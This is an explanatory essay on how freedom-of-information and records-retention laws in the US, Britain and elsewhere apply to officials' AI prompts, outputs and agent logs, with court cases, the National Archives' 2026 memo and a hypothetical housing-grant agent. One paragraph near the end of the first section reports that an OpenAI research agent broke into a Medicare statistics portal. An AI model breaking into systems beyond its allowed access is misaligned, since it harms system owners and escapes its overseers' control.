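# Freedom-of-information and regulatory access to government and economic decisions made with AI

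## How access laws work and what an AI system leaves behind

An access law, also called a freedom-of-information or public-records law, gives the public a right to obtain information that public bodies hold. The United States has a federal one, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and each state has its own. These laws apply to records, meaning recorded information that the particular law covers, so people can't use them to request reasoning that an official never wrote down. But officials write down a great deal, and for decades a person who wanted to know why an agency had refused a licence could ask for the memos, letters and (later) emails that preceded the refusal.

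Officials now do part of that work with AI systems. An official types a prompt, which is a question or an instruction, and the system returns an output. A log, the stored history of the system's activity, may keep both. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes such logs from Kingsland, Georgia. The city had passed an ordinance on data centers without a public hearing, and the city manager then asked ChatGPT to reword a text so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. According to the logs, which the publication Transformer obtained, ChatGPT had also written most of the ordinance. Someone who read only the ordinance could not know either fact. Access laws determine who may see the prompts, outputs and logs, and on what terms. The procedure they set is much older than chatbots, and a request for a chat log has to go through it like any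 other request.

### From request to appeal

Under FOIA, whose full text is on govinfo, the US government's site for official publications, any person may request records if the request "reasonably describes" them. According to *Freedom of Information Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), this means that an employee who knows the subject could find the records with a reasonable amount of effort. A request for "everything to do with AI" would probably fail that test, but a request for the prompts that one office typed into one chatbot in March would probably pass. The requester can even have an AI system write the request. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, accepts this in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which says that public authorities must answer such requests if they meet the ordinary formal requirements,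 however long and repetitive they are.

The agency then searches, by hand or by automated means. If the requester sues, the agency has to show that it searched in good faith, using methods it could reasonably expect to find the material. If staff search with AI, their prompts can become part of that proof. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an August 2026 memo from the US National Archives, gives the example of an agency whose staff must keep such prompts in the case file.

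The agency then reviews the records for exemptions, which are legal grounds for withholding records that the law otherwise covers. FOIA has nine, and the ones most likely to matter for AI protect classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, personal privacy, and the drafts and advice that precede a decision (the deliberation exemption). An exemption rarely covers a whole document, and the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Normally it must also mark how much it deleted and under which exemption. In a chat log, for example, the agency could black out an applicant's medical details but release the question that the official asked about her.

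The agency has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, and it must give reasons. It can take ten more in unusual circumstances, such as when the request covers a very large number of records. This deadline applies only to the decision. The records must follow "promptly", which in practice can mean a long wait. An agency that misses the deadline generally loses the right to charge for the search, and the requester may go straight to court.

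After a refusal the requester can appeal to the head of the agency, who again has 20 working days, and then to a federal court. The judge reviews the refusal afresh and may read the disputed records in private. Other access laws provide for an appeal to an independent body before the case reaches court. In Scotland the requester asks the authority for a review, appeals to the Scottish Information Commissioner and can then appeal against the Commissioner's decision, according to the menu beside the Commissioner's *Using AI to make FOI requests*. In Pennsylvania the independent body is the Office of Open Records. The public broadcaster WITF appealed to it after the governor's office refused to release employees' ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen agencies, and the Office largely upheld the refusal, according to WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited*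 (2026).

### Who has to justify a refusal

Under FOIA's presumption of disclosure, an agency must release a requested record unless it shows a ground for withholding it. The requester does not have to explain why she wants the record. If the dispute goes to court, the agency carries the burden of proof.

Congress enacted FOIA in 1966, but the strength of the presumption of disclosure long depended on who was president. Under Carter, the Justice Department would defend a refusal in court only if an exemption applied and disclosure would also be contrary to the public interest. ACUS recounts that Reagan's attorney general dropped that policy, Clinton's brought it back, George W. Bush's dropped it again, and Obama's restored a version based on foreseeable harm. In 2016 Congress added the foreseeable-harm test to the statute.

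Withholding therefore takes two steps. The agency must show that the record fits an exemption, and then that it reasonably foresees harm to the interest which that exemption protects. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* quotes a court to the effect that the exemption alone no longer suffices. Training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals (2024) cite the Senate report on the amendment, which rules out "speculative or abstract fears" and fear of embarrassment as grounds. Had a federal official typed the Kingsland prompt, the awkwardness of it would be no reason to withhold it. (The test falls away where another law forbids disclosure.)

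Melissa Melewsky, a media lawyer at Pennsylvania's newspaper association, applies the same logic to the state's law. Quoted by WVIA, she calls every AI chat "presumptively public" until an agency proves otherwise, which the Office's ruling shows an agency can often do. The presumption also helps only with records that exist and that the law covers, and there may be no record if an official has switched off the chat history.

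### Public access and regulator access

The procedure above gives public access to information that government holds. Anyone can use it, and newspapers can publish what is released. In Washington State, two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. A request in Britain similarly obtained a minister's ChatGPT prompts. HeraldNet's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025), a reprint of the Cascade PBS story, compares a ChatGPT prompt with the resulting letter from the mayor of Bellingham, which supported a Native nation's application for a state grant. The mayor's assistant had given ChatGPT the state's call for proposals and asked it to write the letter and include some facts about violence in Native communities. About half the sentences in the final version matched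 the output in full or in part. None of the records the reporters reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although state guidance says such documents should be labeled.

Regulator access is a regulator's legal power to inspect a company's records, data or software. It reaches further than public access, but the regulator usually does not make what it sees public. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, national authorities get full access to the documentation of a high-risk AI system (the Act's class for uses with serious consequences for safety or rights) and to the data its maker used to train and test it. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and if tests based on the documentation and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Confidentiality rules cover everything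 they obtain. These powers are mostly not yet usable, because the rules on high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The Commission is already using its powers over the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In late August 2026 its AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety and security and another for more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not publish the list of recipients. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, first named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview in October.

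Access laws tend to restrict public requests for information that regulators collect from companies, even though regulators are public bodies. FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a separate exemption covers bank examination reports.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

How much a log matters depends on how much of the decision the AI system made, so it helps to distinguish systems that assist with drafting, recommend a decision, decide automatically or act as agents.

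When an official uses AI as a drafting aid, she asks for text, edits it and is responsible for it. The Bellingham letter is an example, and so, generally, are the five common uses the National Archives lists: answering research questions, summarizing documents, writing first drafts, summarizing meetings and revising text. The official's reasons may still be in her emails or her memory.

A recommendation is a score, ranking or proposed outcome that an official accepts or rejects. *Government by Algorithms at the Light of Freedom of Information Regimes* (Gutiérrez David, 2023) cites Dutch software whose predictions supported decisions on nitrogen emission permits for livestock farms. The Dutch Council of State warned in 2017 that such software could be a black box to the people affected, because they could not check the choices, data and assumptions in it.

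In an automatic decision, the system's output takes effect without human judgment in the individual case. BOSCO, the program that checks whether Spanish households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills, comes close to this. A Spanish court judgment concerns its source code.

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and acts through other software, so it may open files, query databases and send messages before anyone sees a result. Official thinking is least developed on agents. The Archives' five uses do not include them, though the memo leaves room for more guidance. The European Commission, in an answer given before August 2026, described its regulatory considerations on agents as preliminary.

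The line between recommendations and automatic decisions is not sharp. An official who approves three hundred recommendations in an afternoon without opening a file has made automatic decisions, even if the procedure manual calls them something else. OrangeSlices AI's *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*, a trade-site proposal older than the Archives' memo, would make the required records depend on the type of use. For a summary, an agency would keep the prompt, the output and the metadata. For an eligibility decision with no human involved, it would keep input and output logs, a map of the decision and a trace back to the policy. That seems sensible, because when people do less of the work, their emails will contain less evidence of how the decision was made.

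### A housing agency and its log

Suppose a city housing agency has money for 150 home-repair grants and receives 600 applications. It buys an AI agent from a vendor to rank the applications. The agent reads each application, checks the stated income against a benefits database, looks up the building's inspection history, and writes a score with a short justification. An official goes through the ranked list, moves a few names, and approves it.

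The agency is hypothetical but plausible. Gutiérrez David mentions systems that predict the vulnerability of homeless families so that governments can plan shelter and permanent housing. In June 2025 the legal organization Democracy Forward sued the US Department of Housing and Urban Development under FOIA for records of AI use, including instructions, inputs, outputs and recommendations. According to the National Law Review, the case has produced no reported ruling on whether those materials are agency records.

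One run of the agent can leave eight kinds of material behind.

| Part of the log | At the housing agency |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The official's instruction to rank the applications by urgency of repair |
| System instructions | Standing text that the vendor or the agency wrote in advance for every run, such as the weight to give to children in the household |
| Documents supplied | The applications, proofs of income and grant rules |
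| Output | The scores, the justifications and the ranked list |
| Reasoning text | Intermediate text that the model writes before an answer or action, also called chain of thought |
| Actions through other software | Each database query, with its time and result |
| Model version | The exact model and settings in use that day |
| Human edits | The names that the official moved, and her approval |

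An applicant with a leaking roof who came 212th may want to know why. The output gives her a score and a paragraph of justification. She could learn from the prompt and the system instructions that the agency favored households with children, a policy choice she could contest. The record of actions might be more useful to her if it showed, for example, that the agent pulled the inspection history of the wrong building. An auditor would need the documents and the model version to rerun the ranking, and the result might still differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The human edits help show whether anyone exercised judgment.

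The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to know a chatbot's prompts, training data and programming because together they determine what it produces, just as the public is entitled to know which people helped to shape a policy. This description of how chatbots work is broadly right, but the entitlement is harder to establish because the training data and programming usually belong to the vendor, and the agency may never have held them. The argument is much stronger for what the agency itself wrote, supplied or changed.

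The eight parts are also stored in different places. At the housing agency, the edits might be in the case file, the queries in the database's own records, and the reasoning text on the vendor's servers. Some of this material may not exist because, as the National Archives points out, certain products let the user turn the log off.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the official response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November after a senator's request. Those pages show hour by hour how officials learned of the breach and whom they told. OpenAI held the records of the agent's own activity, and had found the breach itself by reviewing billions of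 past runs.

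## When prompts, outputs and logs count as public records

A request for a chat log can succeed only if the access law counts the log as a record. FOIA covers "agency records" but does not define the term, so courts have had to. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), in which a publisher of tax news sought copies of federal court rulings from the Justice Department. The Court held that material is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. An agency controls material that came into its possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties. It therefore did not matter that courts, which FOIA does not cover, had written the rulings. The agency bears the burden of proving that material is not an agency record.

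A chatbot's output can therefore be an agency record even though a company's model wrote it. Most of the argument is about control. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, named four factors:

- whether the document's creator intended to keep or give up control over it
- whether the agency can use and dispose of it as it sees fit
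- how far agency staff have read it or relied on it
- how far the agency has integrated it into its record system or files

The same court has conceded that these factors leave much undecided, and it also weighs anything else that bears on how the agency made, kept and used the document. As of August 2026, according to the National Law Review, no reported federal appeals decision had directly addressed ChatGPT conversations. Lawyers have to argue from older cases about browser histories, private email and medical research data.

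### Browser histories and chats that nobody else has read

The browser case is the least encouraging for requesters. Cause of Action Institute, a transparency group, asked for about six months of browsing history from four senior officials, including the White House budget director and the secretary of agriculture. In *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget*, Judge Rao (2021) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the histories were not agency records. Both agencies generally let staff delete their histories, and the browsers erased the rest within a few months. The agencies looked at an employee's history only in special circumstances, such as suspected misconduct. Most importantly, nobody had used these histories for agency business, and actual use is often the decisive factor. The group argued that the agencies could have kept tighter control, but the court counted only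 the control they actually exercised.

Software stores chat logs automatically, as it does browser histories, and users can often delete both. But a browser history only lists the addresses an official visited, while a chat contains the question she asked and the text she then pasted into a letter. The National Law Review reasons that deliberately using a chat this way could make it an agency record.

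That is plausible, but Rao also held that the agencies did not have to rule out use by the four officials themselves. Use by employees other than the author is what mainly matters, and the court had earlier held that appointment calendars were not agency records although the people who kept them used them. An official's chat that no colleague ever opened might fail on the same ground, even if it shaped her decision. Once she emails the output to a colleague or saves it to a case file, the agency has plainly obtained it. But people tend to circulate the output and not the prompt, and in a case like Kingsland's the prompt is the part that the public would want to see. (Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records also treated unshared chats differently from shared ones, though it did so by applying an exemption.)

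The housing agency's ranked list should easily count as an agency record (if the agency were a federal one), because the official who approves it relies on it, even though she did not write it. The hundreds of database queries in the AI agent's log are more like a browser history, because software generated them and perhaps nobody has looked at them. Rao even doubted, in a footnote, whether an agency "creates" a history that its browser writes automatically, though the agencies had not disputed that they did.

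A requester has the strongest case when the agency runs the system itself, sets the retention period, can export conversations and reviews the logs for errors. An agency that does none of this has a better argument that it holds no agency records, which perversely rewards careless management. The main check on this incentive is archives law, which has its own definition of a record and separate duties to preserve records.

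### Personal accounts

Officials also use chatbots through accounts that their employer does not run. The closest precedent concerns John Holdren, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and received some work email at an account with his former research center. When the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, asked for those emails, the office refused to search for them because a private organization controlled the account. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument, though Judges Sentelle and Srinivasan gave different reasons. Sentelle, who wrote for the court, reasoned that a department head could not avoid disclosing paper files by leaving them at his daughter's house, because an agency acts through its officials and a record that one of them holds remains the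 agency's record.

Sentelle added that the company that owns the email domain does not control the messages to the exclusion of the person who uses the account. The same seems true of ChatGPT, since OpenAI stores the conversations but the official can open, copy and export them.

The court decided only that the agency could not dismiss the request because of where Holdren's emails were. It did not decide whether any of them were agency records. In his concurrence, Srinivasan also discussed an earlier case in which Henry Kissinger had claimed the notes of his telephone calls as his personal papers and given them to the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court held that the State Department no longer had them to disclose. On Srinivasan's reading, the same would apply to an official who takes documents home and refuses to return them because she considers them hers. The agency could discipline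 her, but FOIA would not help the requester. An official who insists that her ChatGPT account is private might be in the same position.

### Logs that only the vendor holds

The hardest records to reach are those that stay on a vendor's servers. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors sought the raw data from a long study of diabetes drugs. The federal government had paid about $15 million for the study, and the Food and Drug Administration had relied on its findings when it proposed new warning labels. Its grant rules gave the funding agency the right to see the data and take permanent custody of them, but it had never done so. The Court held that FOIA applies to records an agency has obtained, not to records it could have obtained, so the FDA's reliance on the study did not bring the data under FOIA.

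A contract clause allowing an agency to export its AI logs therefore does not make them agency records; the agency has to export them. If the housing agency were federal and had never collected the reasoning text from its vendor, an applicant could not use FOIA to make it do so, no matter how much the ranking depended on that text.

There are two reasons to think that a vendor's logs are easier to obtain than the diabetes data. First, *Burka* concerned survey data on smoking that were not on the agency's premises. Sentelle and Srinivasan recount that the agency had forbidden its contractor to release the data, and that the D.C. Circuit ordered disclosure because the agency had "constructive control" of them. Second, the statute's definition of "record", as quoted in FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA*, includes information that a government contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes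 of records management". This fits a vendor that stores an agency's chat archive under contract, but probably not one that keeps logs for its own purposes, such as fixing faults in its product.

Who wrote the material also matters. The doctors in *Forsham* generated their own data, whereas an official who types a prompt creates it in the course of her duties, no matter where the vendor stores it. Her agency would still have to control the prompt for it to count as a record, but could hardly deny having had a part in creating it. The agency could deny having had a part in creating system instructions that the vendor wrote and never showed it.

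Democracy Forward's lawsuit against the federal housing department could test some of this because it seeks the prompts and outputs themselves. The case is before the federal trial court in Washington, which must follow the D.C. Circuit's rulings, so all the decisions above apply.

### Information that a British authority holds

Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers recorded information that a public authority holds, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies this to AI. If staff use an AI tool for work, both their prompts and its outputs fall under the Act. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it whenever a request covers them. The ICO also tells authorities to move official material from these tools into their own records systems, with suitable retention periods. An authority cannot withhold an output merely because it is wrong, but should tell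 the requester if it doubts the accuracy.

This guidance does not require a second official to have read the chat. An unshared prompt that might fail the American test is therefore covered in Britain if the authority holds it, though exemptions may still apply. The guidance is the regulator's view of the law, not a court's.

The outcome of the best-known British request depended on how it was worded. On 14 January 2025 *New Scientist* asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and pointed to OpenAI's instructions for exporting it. DSIT's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records the outcome on 11 February as "information withheld". According to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, the department withheld the history because it included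 personal prompts and responses. The magazine asked again the same day, but only for what Kyle had typed and received in his capacity as secretary of state. The department released that on 11 March, as DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) shows.

The contents were harmless. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would give him a wide audience, and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. One data expert told *New Scientist* that the release surprised him and could set a precedent across government. Any precedent would be informal because one department's decision to disclose does not bind another, but other ministers would find it awkward to argue that prompts are not information.

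Drawing on the case, the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran thinks freedom-of-information law in Ireland could extend to chatbots (Gazette.ie, *FOI act could cover use of AI tools*, 2025). The firm points to Irish government guidance that records in unofficial systems and private accounts are covered if they relate to a public body's official functions and the body has a legal right to procure them. If that reasoning applies to chatbots, Irish law would reach some vendor-held logs that *Forsham* puts beyond FOIA, because in Ireland a right to obtain the log would be enough.

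### What the Washington cities released

The Washington cities that the two broadcasters asked for ChatGPT logs generally did not dispute the definition of a public record. Everett and Bellingham answered fastest and most fully, while Seattle was still releasing its logs in installments when the story appeared. Much of the material must have come from accounts outside any city system. Everett had paid for four employees' subscriptions, and other staff used the free version. Some conversations end with the employee asking ChatGPT, "How do I export my ChatGPT history?"

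If employees export their own accounts, the city depends on them to hand over everything, and conversations they have already deleted may be gone.

Most of the uses HeraldNet describes are mundane, such as fixing code, formatting spreadsheets, summarizing meetings and softening the tone of emails. Others are closer to government decisions. Staff asked for criteria for evaluating contracts, summaries of public comments, and updates to the comprehensive plans that guide a city's development. One Everett employee uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked which policy questions the city should consider. When an elderly man in Bellingham wrote that he could not afford his utilities, an official pasted his email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response."

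In July 2024, Everett's IT department told city staff to label AI-generated material that they released to outside audiences for policy decisions, but staff still left out labels. The following spring, the mayor sent a member of Congress a letter supporting a bill on police drones. ChatGPT had written the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt, and the letter included no disclosure of this. The mayor could not remember whether her staff had told her that ChatGPT wrote it.

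The cities redacted some passages, such as code for tracking homeless encampments and details of an active police investigation. But the logs they released also included employees' requests for help with cover letters for other jobs. The first request for Kyle's history failed because of this sort of personal material. A requester can avoid that problem by limiting her request to official business, but she then has to trust the agency to sort the chats honestly.

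### No duty to create a new record

Access laws give a right to existing records, and an agency does not have to create a new one to answer a request. This rule was easy to apply to paper but is harder to apply to databases, because almost any answer from a database involves some processing. Jake Karr (2023), in *Freedom of Information Laws and Access to Government Data*, notes that requesters had to go to court to establish that searching a database is not creating a record. He also describes two cases from 2023 that went further, one of which he helped to litigate.

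The American Civil Liberties Union wanted data that would let it follow individual immigrants from arrest to deportation. The immigration agency, ICE, links the tables in its databases by each person's identification number. It blacked out the numbers for privacy and released dozens of tables that no one could connect. The ACLU had proposed replacing each number with a random but unique one, and ICE objected that this would create new records. A federal appeals court in New York sided with the ACLU, ruling that ICE could keep the numbers private but had to preserve the public's ability to link the records. An Arizona appeals court ruled the same way when journalists asked the state's Medicaid agency for data on decisions about disability benefits.

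Suppose a requester asks the housing agency for every prompt from March that contains the word "roof", together with the agent's actions in the same runs. This is a search, and the agency should have to carry it out if it controls the log. The ICE case suggests that the agency should also have to keep the link between a prompt and the actions that followed, with random numbers in place of the applicants' names. Without that link, the requester would not know which database queries followed which prompt. But she could not make the agency work out how many applicants lost points because the agent looked up the wrong building. That would take a review of the cases, and unless someone has already done one, there is no record to release.

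Suppose the applicant who came 212th asks the agency to run the model on her case again, or to run it as if she had two children. The result might tell her more than anything in the file, but the agency can refuse because that text did not exist when she made the request. It can also refuse to ask the model for a new explanation of her score. Karr, who reads the two rulings generously, accepts that access laws might not require governments to produce new explanations of their data.

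She could instead request the prompt, the agency's instructions, her own documents and the name of the model version, and try rerunning the case herself if the vendor still offers that version. If the agency reruns the case, perhaps to prepare for her appeal, the result is a new record that she or anyone else can request, subject to the exemptions.

### Which bodies the law covers

None of this helps if the access law does not cover the body that used the AI system. FOIA applies to federal agencies, but courts have exempted units of the Executive Office of the President whose only function is to advise and assist the president. The most important current dispute is over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which is formally part of the Executive Office. DOGE, the unit associated with Elon Musk, drove mass firings and contract cancellations in 2025.

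In January 2025 the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked DOGE for organizational charts, financial disclosures and other records. The government replied that DOGE only gives advice. According to CREW's *Brief in Opposition for Respondent Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington* (2026), courts decide whether a unit exercises substantial independent authority by looking at how closely it works with the president, what powers he has delegated to it and whether it has a self-contained structure. In March 2025 a trial judge found that DOGE was probably covered by freedom-of-information law, partly because the president's order told it to "implement" his agenda, not just advise on it.

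That ruling was preliminary. When the government contested the facts, the judge let CREW collect evidence about DOGE's powers, and the parties have been fighting about that evidence since. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the part of his order that would have revealed DOGE's recommendations and whether agencies followed them. CREW dropped those demands, and the D.C. Circuit let the rest of the evidence collection go ahead in July 2025. It refused to rehear the case that December, according to the Supreme Court docket for *U.S. Doge Service v. United States District Court* (2026). On 13 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal. It will probably hear argument in early 2027 and decide by that summer, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE*.

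The government argues that evidence-gathering intrudes on the confidentiality of presidential advisers and would give CREW much of what it wants before any court has decided whether FOIA applies. Its lawyers say Congress excluded advisory bodies from FOIA to prevent this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records* (2026). CREW answers that a president could otherwise keep a powerful body outside FOIA by putting it in the Executive Office and obscuring what it does. CREW's argument seems stronger, since an outsider cannot prove that a unit has real power if only the unit has the evidence. But the justices may decide only how much evidence CREW can collect, and leave open whether FOIA covers DOGE.

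In its 2025 order, the Supreme Court wrote that whether FOIA covers a unit "cannot turn on the entity's ability to persuade." On that reasoning, a White House unit that used an AI system to rank grants or contracts would still be an adviser even if agencies accepted every ranking, and its prompts and logs would be outside FOIA. The rankings might still be covered, because under *Tax Analysts* a document from an exempt body becomes an agency record once a covered agency obtains it in the course of its duties. A requester who cannot get the log from the unit could therefore ask the agencies for the rankings they received.

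## Which AI records governments must keep

Nobody can obtain a log that an agency has already deleted, even if it clearly counted as a record. Before a request arrives, archives law governs what officials must keep, for how long, and when they may destroy it. For US federal agencies the main statute is the Federal Records Act, which the National Archives oversees. The Archives may learn of a problem only after records have been lost. In November 2025 the National Archives (2025) wrote to the Justice Department about an allegation that the head of one of its working groups had conducted government business in apps that automatically delete messages. If the allegation is true, anyone who requests those messages under FOIA will probably get nothing.

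The Archives' memo of 21 August 2026 applies the Act to AI. Over 3.4 million people across the federal government used AI that May, according to an official cited in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, so how agencies interpret the memo affects whether many chats are kept.

### When AI use creates a record

Under the Act, a federal record is recorded information that an agency made or received in the course of public business and that it has preserved, or ought to preserve, as evidence of its activities or for the value of the information. The National Archives stresses the second condition. It concludes that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, and that the answer depends on what people do with the material. Agencies should ask whether they

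- used it in official business
- relied on it in making a decision
- circulated it to others
- integrated it into their systems
- had control over it
- must keep it for some other business or legal reason

The Archives does not rank these factors or say how many must be present. Several overlap with the factors courts use to decide whether FOIA covers a document. This overlap weakens archives law as a check on careless agencies, because an agency that never exports its chats has fewer records to keep as well as fewer that FOIA covers.

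An agency has not necessarily "received" a ChatGPT or Claude chat stored on the vendor's servers until someone downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes. Prompts are likely records if the agency has saved them in its own system and someone has also circulated them or used them for more than personal convenience. If an official drafts a regulation with a free account and pastes only the result into her document, the prompt may not be a record, even though she used it for official business, because no agency system has captured it.

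The Archives partly closes this gap. Material that an agency's retention policies do not mention can still be "appropriate for preservation", but only if the agency decides it needs the material for legal or business reasons.

### Logs and software

A log of an employee's queries and results, which the Archives calls an audit trail, may be a non-record even if the agency keeps such logs for all staff. According to the Archives, "mere retention" in the AI system does not make it a record. In one of its two scenarios, an employee researching a white paper turns the log on so that she can look back at her early questions, but her assignment changes and she never uses or shares the answers. Her prompts and the answers are likely non-records. In the other, security staff who suspect an employee of misusing resources extract his AI log and use it to investigate him. That log becomes a federal record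 and belongs in the case file.

An agency may therefore be free to delete log entries one day and required to keep the same entries the next, which it can do only if it has not already deleted them.

Commercial software such as Gemini or ChatGPT is not a record. Software is a record if the agency writes it, pays a contractor to write it, or modifies a commercial product so much that the code is unique. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* reports that "uses" of commercial programs are likely not records, but the exclusion covers only the software, not what officials type into it. According to the Archives, copies of agency records used to train an AI system are likely records, while data that the agency must return to a vendor afterwards are not.

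This makes some sense, since the Archives doesn't need a copy of ChatGPT from every agency. But it also means nobody in government has to preserve the model that ranked a set of applications, so an auditor who wants to rerun the ranking depends on the vendor.

### When an agency may delete a record

An agency may delete non-records at any time. It may delete a federal record only under a schedule, a rule approved by the National Archives that sets how long agencies must keep records of a given type. The schedule usually depends on what kind of document the AI system produced, so an email it wrote falls under the schedule for emails and a final report under the schedule for reports.

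Agencies may delete two categories of records much sooner. A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for any financial or legal obligation. The agency may destroy it once it is no longer needed. An intermediary record is one that the agency used to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it as soon as the later record exists.

Many prompts look like intermediary records. On the memo's one-line definition, the prompt behind a letter becomes disposable when the letter is finished. A federal counterpart of the Kingsland city manager might delete his request to ChatGPT the same afternoon, before anyone outside knew there was something to ask for. (The definition summarizes General Records Schedule 5.2, and a careful agency would check the schedule itself for further conditions.)

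The general schedules do not yet cover agencies' AI policy documents or their records on training AI. An agency that wants to delete them must first get its own schedule approved.

### One day at the housing agency

Suppose the housing agency is federal. The official first asks a chatbot how other cities define urgent repairs, but doesn't use the answer. The agent then ranks the 600 applications, and she moves a few names and approves the list. Her team later meets to discuss it, and she emails everyone an AI-generated summary of the meeting. The Archives has not ruled on a case like this, so the table gives only the most natural reading of its memo.

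| Material | Likely status | When the agency may delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Her unused question about other cities | Non-record | At any time |
| The prompt telling the agent to rank the applications | Record, if the agency saved it in its own system | Once the list exists, if the prompt is intermediary |
| Ranking instructions that the agency wrote | Record, if they count as code or system documentation | When the schedule for that material allows |
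| Standing instructions inside the vendor's product | Non-record, as part of commercial software | At any time, if it has a copy |
| Applications and proofs of income | Record, with or without AI | When the schedule for grant files allows |
| Ranked list, scores and justifications | Record | When the schedule for grant files allows |
| Reasoning text on the vendor's server | Probably a non-record, because the agency never received it | The vendor decides, subject to its contract |
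| Log of the agent's database queries | Non-record until the agency captures it and uses it | At any time before then |
| The vendor's model | Non-record | The vendor decides |
| Note of the model version | Probably a record of how the system operates | When the schedule for system records allows |
| Her changes to the list and her approval | Record | When the schedule for grant files allows |
| The meeting summary she emailed | Record | When the schedule for such summaries allows |

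The agency must keep the applications, the list and the approval, most of which it would have kept if staff had ranked the applications by hand. It may discard much of the material that exists only because an agent did the ranking, including the queries and the reasoning text. One of those queries would show the applicant who came 212th that the agent had looked up the wrong building. That query becomes a record if the agency uses the log to investigate her complaint, but she is unlikely to complain about the error unless she already knows about it.

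An agency could reach a better result under the same memo, because the Archives also reminds agencies that their recordkeeping must protect the legal and financial rights of people the government affects and allow proper scrutiny by Congress. An agency that took this seriously would keep the entire run at least until the deadline for appeals had passed.

The example also shows how badly the memo fits agents. All five uses that the Archives lists involve a person who asks for something, gets an answer, and can say whether she relied on it or passed it on. At the housing agency, the official relied on the list, but only the agent used the inspection histories. If use by software counts as reliance by the agency, nearly every line of the log is a record, because the agent acted on nearly every line, but hardly any line is a record if only human reliance counts. Even on the broad reading, the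 agency might be free to delete the log, because the lines could be intermediary to the list. A better rule would require the agency to keep the log of a run for as long as it must keep the decision that the run produced.

### The case for and against a narrow definition

A duty to keep every chat from millions of users would be expensive, because the chats must be stored, protected, and sorted when a request comes in. The law has also long let officials throw away rough notes that they neither shared nor relied on. Trying out half-formed ideas on a chatbot is much like writing such notes, and if every such conversation stayed on file, some officials would switch to tools that keep no records.

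The main problem with the narrow reading is that the agency decides what it relied on. The Archives gives each agency "principal responsibility" for judging whether AI material is a record, which FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes as a gray area open to many interpretations. The judgment will often fall to the official who typed the prompt, who may be the only person who knows about it and may be embarrassed by it. She may also misjudge what influenced her. If she rejects an option because of a chatbot's answer, she could honestly call the answer research she never used, even though it changed the decision.

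The comparison with rough notes is also weaker than it looks, because notes mostly contain an official's own thoughts, while a chat includes text generated by a company's product. The narrow reading seems fine for idle research but is hard to defend when the output affects what a particular person receives from the government.

Britain's information regulator avoids the question of reliance by asking only whether staff used the tool for work. But its guidance concerns access law, which defines a record differently from archives law. In the United States, whether material is a record under the Federal Records Act depends on whether it deserves preservation as evidence, while under FOIA it depends mainly on whether the agency controls the material. An agency that stores all its employees' chats and can export them may hold agency records under FOIA even if the Archives would call most of them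 non-records. It would then have to process a request for chats that it could have deleted the day before the request arrived. In the cover notice to *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*, Fischer (2026) limits the guidance to the Federal Records Act, so an agency cannot refuse a FOIA request simply by citing the memo.

### The president's chatbot records

A separate statute, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, covers the White House. It makes official White House records the property of the United States and sends most of them to the National Archives when an administration ends. Congress passed it after disputes over Richard Nixon's papers. Before that, presidents had decided for themselves what to do with their papers for some 200 years. Every president complied with the act until 2026, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026).

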